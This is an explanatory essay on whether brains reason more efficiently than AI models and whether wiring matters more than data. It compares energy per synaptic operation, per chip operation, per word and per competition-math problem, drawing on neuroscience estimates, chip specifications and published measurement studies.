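# Whether brains reason more efficiently than AI models, and whether wiring matters more than training data

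## The two claims and the terms they depend on

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. It learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. The idea came from neuroscience. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such cells could carry out simple calculations. Yasemin Saplakoglu recounts this history in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, descend from that early model. They now hold conversations, write software and solve open problems in mathematics, so people compare them with the brain.

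Comparisons of brains with AI models tend to produce two claims. The efficiency claim is that brains reason far more efficiently than artificial networks. The wiring claim is that they do so because of how their neurons connect, so that wiring would matter more than training data. *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) comes close to joining the two. It describes a computer model by Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo, who arranged simulated neurons to minimise energy use and found that the best arrangement tends towards a sphere. Even so, Wang writes that it "remains unclear" why the brain works so efficiently.

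Either claim can be true without the other. A brain might use little energy because of its chemistry, with wiring playing a small part, and a good wiring plan might reduce the number of examples a learner needs without reducing its energy use.

### The brain in numbers

A neuron receives signals from other neurons and fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when their combined effect crosses a threshold. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's spike acts on another neuron, and its strength determines how large the effect is. Riaz writes in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* that a synapse's strength is both a stored memory and part of the calculation, so the brain does not have to fetch information from somewhere else. An ordinary chip keeps memory and processor apart and uses energy to move data between them.

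*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) collects the usual figures for the human brain: 86 billion neurons, 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, about 20 watts of power, and an average of 0.7 spikes per neuron per second. These figures imply an average of roughly 1,200 to 12,000 synapses per neuron.

These numbers are less certain than their frequent repetition suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces the 86 billion to a 2009 study of four male brains, which supports an average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study by another group used the same method on five female brains and found 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. The synapse count is a bigger problem for comparisons with AI, because estimates of it vary tenfold. The firing rate is uncertain too. According to The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, neurons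 in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, fire only about 0.1 times a second. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts about 16 billion of the 86 billion neurons in the cortex, so both rates could be right, but choosing one over the other changes a calculation by a factor of seven.

### How a language model is built and run

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, where units multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers, add up the products and pass the result on. Those adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, and most of them are connection strengths. The architecture is the fixed plan of which units there are, how they connect and what each one computes.

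Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer, whose distinctive part is attention. For every token, the model computes a weight for each earlier token and mixes in their information in proportion to those weights. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the larger one has 1.6 trillion parameters. In pretraining, the long first phase, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Here the text contained 33 trillion tokens. In post-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, first on worked examples and then by rewarding good answers, and finally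 trained a single model to imitate them all.

Inference is the use of a trained model, when its parameters no longer change. Olin-Ammentorp points out that people have no separate phases for training and use, and can apply new information as soon as they get it.

If we treat a parameter as the counterpart of a synapse, the larger DeepSeek model has between 60 and 600 times fewer parameters than a brain has synapses. The comparison is rough because a synapse releases chemicals over time and with some randomness, while a parameter is one number in a multiplication.

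### Efficient in what?

Efficiency compares what a system achieves with what it uses, which can be energy, operations, training examples, moves in an unfamiliar task, or time. The ranking of brains and machines depends on which of these one counts. According to The Transmitter, a live conversation with a model such as ChatGPT draws at least 100 times the power of an entire human brain. Olin-Ammentorp finds that language models use less energy per word than a person talking. Both can be right, because power is energy per second and the same chips answer many users at once. Olin-Ammentorp also finds that people use far less energy than the models to learn.

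DeepSeek's smaller model uses 13 billion parameters per token, compared with 49 billion for its larger one, so it needs less compute per token. DeepSeek reports that the smaller model gets comparable results on reasoning tests when allowed a longer chain of thought, which takes more tokens per problem. It still scores lower on knowledge tests.

The comparison also depends on how much of the brain's power is counted. The brain's 20 watts also support sight, balance and breathing. The Transmitter treats this as a reason to think the brain's advantage is even larger, since only a small fraction of the power goes into the conversation. Olin-Ammentorp counts all 20 watts, because a person cannot switch the other functions off.

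It is harder to say what counts as data. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, contrasts a child who learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples with language models that need effectively the whole internet. They differ in sample efficiency, the amount of experience a learner needs to reach a given level. Yet the same paper describes the brain's starting plan as the product of "uncountable 'training' trials over evolutionary history". Whether a child learns from little data therefore depends on whether evolution's trials count as data. If they do, the wiring claim changes too, since inherited wiring would itself be a product of very long, slow training.

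### What counts as wiring

A network of ten units is enough to distinguish the meanings of "wiring." The units are numbered 1 to 10 in a ring, and each sends connections to the next two, making 20 connections in total. For example, unit 1 sends them to units 2 and 3, and unit 9 sends them to units 10 and 1.

Topology is the list of which unit connects to which, regardless of the connections' strength or distance. In the ring, a signal from unit 1 needs five steps to reach unit 10. Replacing the connections 1→2 and 9→10 with 1→10 and 9→2 cuts this to one step, while every unit still has two connections going out and two coming in. Researchers call this degree-preserving rewiring, and it matters because it changes the topology without changing the number of connections.

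Connection density is the share of possible connections that exist. Ten units could have 90 connections (each to nine others), so the ring and its shuffled version both have a density of 22 per cent. In the brain, at most about one in seven million possible connections exists, based on the high synapse count and assuming that no two synapses join the same pair of neurons.

"Sparse" can mean that a network has low density or that few of its units are active at once. Zador and colleagues use the second meaning when they contrast biological circuits, where only a small fraction of neurons fire at any moment, with transformers that multiply through billions of parameters at every step. This contrast now needs some qualification, because the larger DeepSeek model sends each token to a few groups of units and uses about 3 per cent of its parameters to process it.

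Connectivity geometry adds the units' positions and the lengths of their connections to the topology. If the ten units are placed around a table in ring order, every wire is short. Placing them at random with the same 20 connections makes the wires longer but leaves the topology unchanged. Longer wires use more energy in a brain, and *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) lists the very short wiring that a three-dimensional layout allows among the reasons the brain uses so little. The units of a language model have no positions of their own, but the path between memory and processor on the chip that runs the model has a length, and moving data along it uses energy.

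Inductive bias is what a learner favours before it has seen any data. If each of the ten units receives the brightness of one point along a line, the ring combines neighbouring points in one step and distant ones only after several, so it will learn local patterns, such as an edge, more readily than relationships between distant points. The starting values of the connections can also carry a bias. Visual cortex contains edge detectors before any task-specific learning begins, and Zador and colleagues propose giving artificial networks similar starting points instead of random numbers. Data scale is how much data the network sees in training, whether a thousand lines or a billion.

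The example also shows why "more than training data" is hard to pin down. A network with all 90 connections can do whatever the ring does, because training can set the 70 extra strengths to zero. But the ring can need fewer training examples, because it doesn't have to learn that those 70 connections are useless, and less computation, because the hardware doesn't have to process them. The wiring claim is therefore most plausible as a claim about how much data and computation a network needs, and it has to specify which wirings are being compared and how much the amount of training data differs.

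### Who holds what

In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (*Current Biology*, 2026), the neuroscientists Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues sort the brain's ways of saving energy into architectural constraints, signalling strategies and learning algorithms, so wiring falls under only one of the three headings. They also observe that the brain's energy use stays remarkably steady across very different activities, and suggest that "rest-like" background processing does useful work. They do not want engineers to copy biology for its own sake. Zador and colleagues more bluntly call the root cause of AI's inefficiency architectural, but most of what they list is separate memory and constant dense arithmetic, which concern hardware and signalling. Their only item about wiring in the narrow sense is the brain's abundance of feedback connections. They also grant that scaling up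 current methods may well continue to produce gains.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a brain-like algorithm with human-level ability and speed would need something like one consumer gaming chip, even for training from scratch. Byrnes bases this on the view that the human cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that begins in a random state, and whose design must be simple enough to fit in a small genome. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that up to about 100 trillion spikes pass through the brain's synapses each second, close to the arithmetic rate of one such chip. A reader raised the serious objection that the brain's operations are highly sparse and that conventional chips run neural circuits in a fundamentally different way.

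Byrnes's view only partly supports the wiring claim, because it attributes the brain's advantage to how it learns and treats the detailed connections of an adult brain as mostly the result of that learning. In June 2025, Byrnes also expected that language models would never carry out projects such as founding and running a large company unaided. Frontier models have advanced a great deal since then, but that forecast is separate from the estimate of how much computation a brain-like algorithm would need.

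Those who credit scale think most progress comes from larger networks, more data and more computation. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* argued that several rivals to the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match it without substantially beating it, so the architectures must share a bottleneck and most gains must come from scaling. These rivals carry a running summary of the text forward, whereas a transformer looks back at every token. Another commenter replied that the bottleneck could belong to the overall approach all these networks share. I think that reply is good, because similar results from similar designs cannot show that a very different design would do no better. "Scale" also includes the number of connections, so this camp does not credit data alone.

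Others think AI need not resemble a brain. The standard analogy is that engineers do not study birds to build better planes, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* attributes a view like this to Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind. Olin-Ammentorp replies that until drones arrived, no aircraft could do the carrier pigeon's job of delivering one small parcel. The title of the Quanta Magazine article expresses the view that AI need not resemble a brain, though its subtitle presents the brain's cellular diversity and networked complexity as a guide to better AI. Someone who holds that view can accept both claims about brains and still deny that they show engineers what to build.

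Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* argues that modern AI has substantially mastered architectures and learning rules, and that what remains to be learned from the brain is which training signals to use, meaning the measures of error or reward that drive learning. This position is separate from the debate over wiring and data.

### What each kind of evidence can decide

Energy calculations can determine how many joules a brain and a chip use per operation or per word, once researchers have decided what to count. They cannot explain the difference, because brains and chips differ in materials, signalling and wiring. Giving people and models the same test shows who solves more, and in how many moves or how much time. But it compares finished systems, and people's results also reflect their childhood and evolutionary history. Studies of learning from little experience come closer to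 identifying a cause, since researchers can control everything a model has seen, though not what an infant inherits.

Anatomy can establish which neurons connect, how densely and over what distances. But a connectome, a map of every neuron and synapse in a piece of nervous tissue or a whole brain, "does not by itself yield behavior", as Zador and colleagues put it. Rewiring experiments can test how connections affect performance. If only the topology changes, while the units, the data and the number of connections stay the same, then a reliable difference in performance comes from the topology, at least for that network and that task. Scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and computation, cover far larger networks than rewiring experiments do and can be used to estimate how much extra data reduces error. Comparing the curves of two architectures is probably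 the most direct way to test whether wiring or data matters more, but it works only for architectures trained at several sizes, which excludes the human brain.

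## Energy per operation in synapses and chips

The energy a brain uses per operation depends on how many synapses it has, how often its neurons fire and how much power it draws. When a neuron fires, its spike travels to all the synapses it has formed on other neurons, and each arrival at a synapse counts as one synaptic operation. With the low estimate of 100 trillion synapses and an average of 0.7 spikes per second, Olin-Ammentorp gets 70 trillion synaptic operations per second. Dividing by the brain's power draw of 20 watts gives 3.5 trillion operations per second per watt. The high estimate of 1,000 trillion synapses gives 35 trillion per second per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so each synaptic operation uses between 0.03 and 0.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

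The 20-watt figure is the most certain of the three inputs. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes a review of metabolic studies by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, who concluded that effortful tasks use only about 5 per cent more energy than rest.

The firing rate is much less certain. If every neuron fired only 0.1 times a second, the rate The Transmitter gives for cortex, the same calculation would give 0.5 to 5 trillion operations per second per watt. The brain would then look less efficient, even though doing the same thinking with a seventh of the spikes would be more efficient. This is because operations per watt reflect how much energy each operation uses, but not how many operations a task needs.

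### The same measure for chips

A chip's energy per operation depends heavily on its number format, the number of bits it uses for each number. A 16-bit format can distinguish about 65,000 values and a 4-bit format only 16. The energy a multiplication uses rises faster than the number of bits, so chips do far more 4-bit operations per joule than 16-bit ones. Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate that a synapse's strength carries about 4.7 bits of information, so the 4-bit and 8-bit figures are the fairest to compare with the brain.

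Olin-Ammentorp used speed and power figures for 170 AI chips and systems from the Lincoln AI Computing Survey. Most of them fell below even the lower estimate for the brain, 3.5 trillion operations per second per watt. Some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers approached or exceeded it. Olin-Ammentorp extended the trend and thought a digital multiplication might use no more energy than a synaptic operation within the next decade.

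The chips of 2026 use less energy per operation. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt data centre whose 40,000 Rubin processors can together perform 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second in a 4-bit format, or 14 trillion per second per watt. NVIDIA advertises a higher figure of 20 trillion for running trained models, which assumes sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips values close to zero. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), NVIDIA claims that most models need no changes to use sparse arithmetic. Microsoft's *Maia 200* announcement reports more than 10 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, or more than 5 quadrillion 8-bit ones, for a chip with a 750-watt limit.

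| System | Number format | Trillion operations per second per watt | Power counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain (Olin-Ammentorp) | synaptic operations | 3.5 to 35 | whole brain |
| Rubin (NVIDIA) | 4-bit, sparse | 20 | whole data centre |
| Rubin (NVIDIA) | 4-bit | 14 | whole data centre |
| Rubin (NVIDIA) | 8-bit | 7 | whole data centre |
| Rubin (NVIDIA) | 16-bit | 1.6 | whole data centre |
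| Maia 200 (Microsoft) | 4-bit | over 13 | chip alone |
| Maia 200 (Microsoft) | 8-bit | over 6 | chip alone |

The brain would match Rubin's 14 trillion if it had 400 trillion synapses, which is well inside the uncertain range. Chip makers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. If a synaptic operation corresponds to one multiply-and-add, the chip figures must be halved, and the comparison then ranges from a fivefold advantage for the brain to a twofold advantage for Rubin. The chip figures are also peak rates, and processors often run below them because their arithmetic units are waiting for data from memory.

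### What saves energy in a brain and costs it on a chip

A resting neuron keeps most sodium ions outside its membrane and most potassium ions inside. When a signal crosses a synapse, channels open in the receiving neuron and ions flow through them. Pumps then use energy to move the ions back. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* cites findings that signalling at synapses is the largest part of a neuron's energy demand, and that reversing these ion flows accounts for most of it.

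Neurons save energy by firing rarely. By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, a typical neuron with 6,000 synapses receives about 4,200 signals every second but fires only once every 1.4 seconds. Between firings, the synapses it has formed on other neurons have nothing to transmit. AI chips mostly multiply whole tables of numbers at once, including many numbers that hardly affect the result. According to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026), energy use rises with the square of the number of neurons on such hardware, but only in proportion to that number in biological systems. Rubin's sparse arithmetic brings chips slightly closer to how the brain works.

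Synapses save further energy by being unreliable, since a spike often arrives without triggering any transmitter release. Olin-Ammentorp's calculation counts every arrival, so it probably overstates the number of operations.

The brain also does arithmetic with analogue signals. A stronger synapse passes more current, which performs a multiplication, and the currents from thousands of synapses add up on the neuron's membrane. A digital chip needs many switches to do the same multiplication. Analogue signals are noisy, however, so greater precision takes more charge. Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, a long essay on the web forum LessWrong, estimates that an analogue multiplication with 8-bit precision needs about 100,000 charged particles, and that each extra bit takes roughly four times as many. Analogue arithmetic therefore uses little energy at low precision, but by Cannell's estimate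 digital multipliers start to use less at around 8 bits.

Moving numbers takes far more energy than calculating with them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives about 0.02 picojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1,300 picojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. At the same energy per bit, fetching a 4-bit parameter would take about 80 picojoules, or 300 to 3,000 times the energy of a synaptic operation. Reading from the memory beside today's AI processors takes less energy than that, but not hundreds of times less.

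A chip has to make these trips because the memory next to its arithmetic units is small. Olin-Ammentorp cites NVIDIA's older H100 processor, which has 50 megabytes of fast shared memory on the chip and 80 gigabytes of slower memory alongside it. A model with 10 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 10 gigabytes, so at any moment nearly all of it is in the slower memory.

Rubin still has a severe mismatch between memory speed and processor speed. Each second, its memory can deliver 19.2 trillion bytes, or about 38 trillion 4-bit parameters, and its processor can carry out 17.5 quadrillion multiply-and-adds. To run at full speed, the processor has to use each parameter about 450 times per fetch, which in practice means working on many users' requests together.

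The brain avoids these trips because each synapse stores its own strength. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies 4.7 bits per synapse by the number of synapses and estimates that the brain holds 59 to 590 terabytes, 200 to 2,000 times the memory of the largest system in the survey. A full rack of 72 Rubin processors has 20.7 terabytes, so even the low estimate would fill nearly three racks.

Cannell calculates how much energy a graphics processor (GPU) would use to run a brain-sized network without this arrangement. Updating every synapse once would mean moving about 10¹⁵ bits over roughly 3 centimetres, which would take 3,000 joules. At 100 updates a second, that comes to 300 kilowatts. A hundred updates a second is a high estimate, but even at the brain's average firing rate the GPU would use about 2 kilowatts, or 100 times what a brain uses. The brain sends only the neurons' outputs over such distances,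 and there are about 10,000 times fewer of these than synapses.

The brain still uses much more energy for communication than for computation. In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) separated the energy the cortex uses for computation, meaning combining signals inside neurons, from the energy it uses for communication, meaning spikes and transmitter release. Computation accounts for about 1 per cent of the brain's power use, which is 20 watts or less. In the version published in 2021, communication takes 35 times as much energy as computation.

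Brains and chips both use energy to move data, and brains use less because they keep stored values in place and send few signals. This gives some support to the claim that wiring matters, but only if "wiring" means physical layout, since the saving comes from short distances between memory and computation. These calculations don't depend on topology, meaning which neurons connect to which.

### What one synaptic event is worth

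All of these comparisons assume that a spike at a synapse is equivalent to one multiply-and-add, which nobody has established. Chiel and colleagues write that the brain's efficiency in watts per operation may stay unknown until researchers agree on a biological equivalent of a computer's arithmetic operation, which two neuroscientists have named the "BioFlop".

A synaptic event might do more computation than a multiply-and-add. The effect of a spike depends on how recently the synapse was last active, and perhaps on exact timing. The event can also change the synapse's strength, so it contributes to learning as well as to the current calculation, and it may take part in further computation inside the branches of the receiving neuron. But a synaptic event might also do less than a multiply-and-add. A spike is all-or-nothing, so the synapse only adds its strength to the total, which is one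 operation instead of two. Transmission often fails, and many neurons appear to carry overlapping information, so a program that copied every event might do a lot of unnecessary work.

The most thorough attempt to estimate this is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on consultations with more than 30 experts. It estimates how many FLOP per second would be enough to do everything a brain can do. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation.

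Carlsmith starts from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second and allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each. One FLOP covers the simplest models of a synapse, and the upper figure of 100 allows for complications. Carlsmith separately allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second for each neuron to compute whether it fires. This gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which plausibly covers various models of learning too. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's abilities, and puts the chance that they require more than 10²¹ below 10 per cent.

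An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do only about 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, because erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, as described below. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that the brain's abilities require more than this kind of limit allows, but doesn't consider the argument conclusive. Separately, researchers who trained an artificial network to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron needed a large network. If every neuron had to be modelled that way, the whole brain could need about 10²¹ operations per second. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower estimates stronger than those for higher ones, partly because evolution had to build the brain within tight limits on volume, energy and genome size and could never redesign it from scratch.

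Carlsmith also made an estimate that doesn't rely on synapses. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second to match their speed. Scaling this up to account for the share of the brain that does comparable work, and for how much worse the network is than a person, gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the whole brain. This agrees with the range above, but Carlsmith describes the scaling factors as "very made-up".

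Whether brains or chips are ahead depends on which figure in this range is used. At Rubin's rate for 4-bit arithmetic, 10¹³ operations per second would take less than one watt, 10¹⁵ about 70 watts and 10¹⁷ about 7 kilowatts. The brain uses 20 watts, so it could be far less efficient than the chip, a few times more efficient or several hundred times more efficient. If the work needed 16-bit numbers, the chip would use about nine times as much power in each case.

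These budgets also cover only arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes that memory and the connections to it are adequate, though these are weak points of chips. He mentions a brain simulation by the researcher Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store its synapses. Izhikevich did not have that much, so the program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

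The budgets estimate how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does, not how much the brain itself performs. Carlsmith compares this to looking at a steel bridge and working out how many bricks would do the same job. A cleverer design might need less computation than the budgets suggest.

Estimates for simulating the brain's biology are much larger. Chiel and colleagues cite a calculation that mimicking the human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. It used energy figures from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in realistic biological detail. The result is roughly the energy needed to copy the brain's mechanisms on computers unsuited to the job. A machine that only has to match the brain's abilities could leave out most of those mechanisms.

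### How close the brain is to the physical limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0, so the memory has fewer possible states than it had. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the surroundings have to gain what the memory loses, and they gain it as heat. The minimum is known as Landauer's limit:

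E = k × T × ln 2

In the expression kT ln 2, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, kT ln 2 is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A synaptic operation and a 4-bit operation on Rubin each use 10 million to 100 million times as much energy.

Measurements from real nerve cells also show energy use far above Landauer's limit. *Brain activity and cognition* reports a study of blowfly vision in which processing one bit used about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, and equates this with 10,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. The two figures do not match, because that many ATP molecules supply only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, but even the smaller figure is more than 100,000 times the limit.

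Cannell nevertheless argued that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best that a computer of its size could do. Cannell considers the bare limit useless in practice, since a bit held with so little energy would flip at random about half the time, and reliable bits need up to 50 times more. Cannell then modelled a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must spend that energy to pass a bit along. On this model, the brain's wiring needs up to about 1 watt, and its synapses need another 0.1 to 1 watt if they work at 8-bit precision. Cannell puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts.

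The conclusion matters to people who worry about sudden jumps in AI ability. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than physics allows, which would leave machines enormous room to improve after they matched people. If Cannell is right, conventional hardware has little room left to improve.

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Holding a bit reliably does take more energy, but physics allows a computer to recover most of it, so only Landauer's minimum has to become heat. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could in principle use about 1/20,000 of the energy of Cannell's analogue one. This figure counts only the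 energy for erasing the two inputs and assumes that all the steps in between use none, and no existing multiplier comes close to it.

Cannell answered that these savings require reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, and that the claim had always been only about conventional computers. When a commenter objected that the phrase "thermodynamic efficiency limits" suggested something much stronger, Cannell agreed to be more careful to add "for conventional computation".

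The tile model held up less well. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results of a LessWrong contest that offered prizes for checking the argument. Byrnes, one of the winners, pointed out that the voltage on a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises almost simultaneously along its whole length, so no bit is copied from tile to tile and none has to be erased along the way.

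Another winner, spxtr, tested the model against a commercial 100-metre coaxial cable. With 1 watt going in, the cable loses about 0.9 watts as heat and could carry up to 160 billion bits per second. It therefore loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times less than the 10 femtojoules Cannell had given as the minimum. Such cables are too thick to use inside a processor, but a true physical minimum would apply to them too. The usual 10 to 100 femtojoules in chip wires must therefore come from engineering constraints, as spxtr concluded. The contest's organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical" and called the tile model "likely invalid".

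The critics were right about the physics. Cannell's remaining claim is about engineering, that devices with small, warm, ordinary wires cannot do much better than the brain. The 2026 figures fit that claim loosely, since the best 4-bit chips have reached the brain's range but have not clearly beaten it. The figures fit equally well if chips are simply still improving.

The claim also depends on size. Cannell himself estimates that the brain is 10 to 100 times larger than a computer of equivalent power has to be, and shorter wires would use less energy. In the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, one reader proposed making the machine smaller and cooling it harder. Cannell doubted that any coolant could carry the heat away, because halving the radius reduces the surface area by three-quarters but the heat produced by at most half.

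An AI company may not need to match the brain's efficiency. In the discussion below *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimated that running a brain-sized network on GPUs would take about 1 kilowatt per copy, 100 times the brain's power. He added that this hardly matters because human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times more than the energy they use. Power becomes a limit only with very large numbers of machines. In the thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a participant considered machines that each draw 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the brain's power. All the power the world now produces, which the participant put at less than 5 terawatts, would run at most 250 million of them.

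## Energy per problem and the energy cost of learning

A chip and a synapse may use similar energy per operation and still need very different numbers of operations to do the same job. Measuring energy per completed task accounts for this difference. It also avoids the common mistake of comparing power use without considering how much work gets done. For example, *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), a commentary for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the "staggering" power requirements of language models. But a data centre that draws a million times as much power as a brain is still more efficient if it does two million times as much work.

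### Energy per word

The simplest unit of finished work is a spoken word. Olin-Ammentorp starts from a typical conversational speed of 200 words per minute, during which the brain uses 20 joules every second:

20 joules × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word

Most people speak 100 to 300 words per minute, which gives a range of 4 to 12 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp took the measured energy per token of 12 language models and assumed two tokens per word, a high estimate that raises the models' energy per word. They still used clearly less than 6 joules per word.

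That result depends on how the machine is run. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on a server with two graphics processors and measured the power of the whole server, including its fans and power supply. When 16 chat requests arrived every second, the server used 0.92 joules per token, or about 1.8 joules per word, less than a third of what the speaker uses. When it worked on one mathematics problem at a time, it used 29.8 joules per token, or about 60 joules per word, ten times what the speaker uses. The server drew about 1,400 watts in both cases, but it produced about 1,500 tokens per second in the first and 48 in the second.

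Measuring energy per word during speech also makes the brain look more efficient, because people talk much faster than they write. The brain of someone drafting a report at 10 words per minute uses 120 joules per word. Counting words ignores any difference in quality between a person's words and a model's.

### Serving many users at once

The thirtyfold gap between the two server measurements comes mainly from batching, which means processing several users' requests together. One fetch of the model's parameters from memory can then serve all of them. Olin-Ammentorp approximates the energy per token with a short formula:

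energy per token ≈ (mb + k) / b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy for fetching the parameters once, and m is the energy that each request adds. The energy per token is m + k/b, so batching reduces the fetching energy per token but not m. If k is 30 joules and m is 0.5 joules, one request alone uses 30.5 joules per token, a batch of 10 uses 3.5 joules and a batch of 100 uses 0.8 joules. Batches larger than that save little more energy. Increasing the batch size also makes each user wait longer and takes more memory, because the server has to store every conversation it is working on.

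The effect varies between models. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, reran seven set-ups on a server with eight processors, handling one request at a time. Energy per token rose 6.6-fold on average, with a range of 2.9-fold to 18.5-fold. The server ran 11 times slower but drew only 1.5 times less power.

A brain can't batch requests because it holds one conversation at a time, but as Olin-Ammentorp points out, it stays efficient while responding quickly. The right energy figure for a machine depends on how it is used. The batched figure applies to a popular chatbot, which always has many requests waiting. A robot that has to react to its surroundings, or a private computer with one user, is closer to the unbatched figure.

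In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues estimate that the median query to a large service uses 0.31 watt-hours, or about 1,100 joules. They find that well-known public estimates based on unrealistic conditions were 4 to 20 times too high. A brain uses 1,100 joules in 56 seconds, long enough to speak about 190 words, so a person's brain and a large service use roughly the same energy for an ordinary chat answer of a few paragraphs. Oviedo and colleagues also estimate that long reasoning and agent queries use more than ten times as much.

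### Competition mathematics

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) gives an average of 4,625 joules for a problem-solving answer, 25 times as much as for a chat reply. The problem-solving answers contain ten times as many tokens, and each token takes more energy because long answers fill the memory, so fewer requests fit in a batch.

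A timed exam lets us estimate how much energy a person's brain uses per problem. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives strong school students three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. At 20 watts, a contestant's brain uses 14.4 kilojoules per problem. Luo and colleagues measured 313 kilojoules per AIME problem for Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning on, and 178 kilojoules with it off. With reasoning on, the model used about 22 times as much energy as the contestant's brain. It drew about 70 times as much power but finished each problem in under four minutes.

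That ratio has two weaknesses. The first is that the server handled one problem at a time. The model wrote about 10,500 tokens per problem. At the 0.92 joules per token that the same server reached with batched chat requests, those tokens would take 9.7 kilojoules, less than the contestant uses. That estimate is too low for long answers, since Yang and Armour found that the last tokens of a long answer took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first. Still, batching could remove most of the gap.

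The second weakness is that Luo and colleagues do not report how many problems the model solved. The problems also came from the 2022 to 2024 exams, which had been public for years, so the model's training data may have included some of them.

Yang and Armour address both weaknesses by running models under full load on the 2025 and 2026 exams, four times per problem, and dividing the energy used by the number of correct answers. Among the 29 set-ups that solved at least 80 per cent of the problems, the energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 watt-hours.

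The contestant's energy use also has to be divided by the number of correct answers. A brain running at 20 watts uses 60 watt-hours over the three-hour exam. A contestant who solves 12 of the 15 problems, the same 80 per cent, uses 5 watt-hours per correct answer, and one who solves 5 uses 12. At equal accuracy, the most efficient model uses about a third as much energy as a brain, and the least efficient uses ten times as much.

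Yang and Armour measured only the energy used by the graphics processors. They cite Google's finding that serving a model takes about 1.7 times the energy of its active processors, once idle capacity and the rest of the data centre are included. Applying that factor raises the range to 2.6 to 85 watt-hours, and the best model is still twice as efficient as the contestant. The comparison favours the brain in one respect, because few students solve 12 problems and the contestant used as the standard is exceptional.

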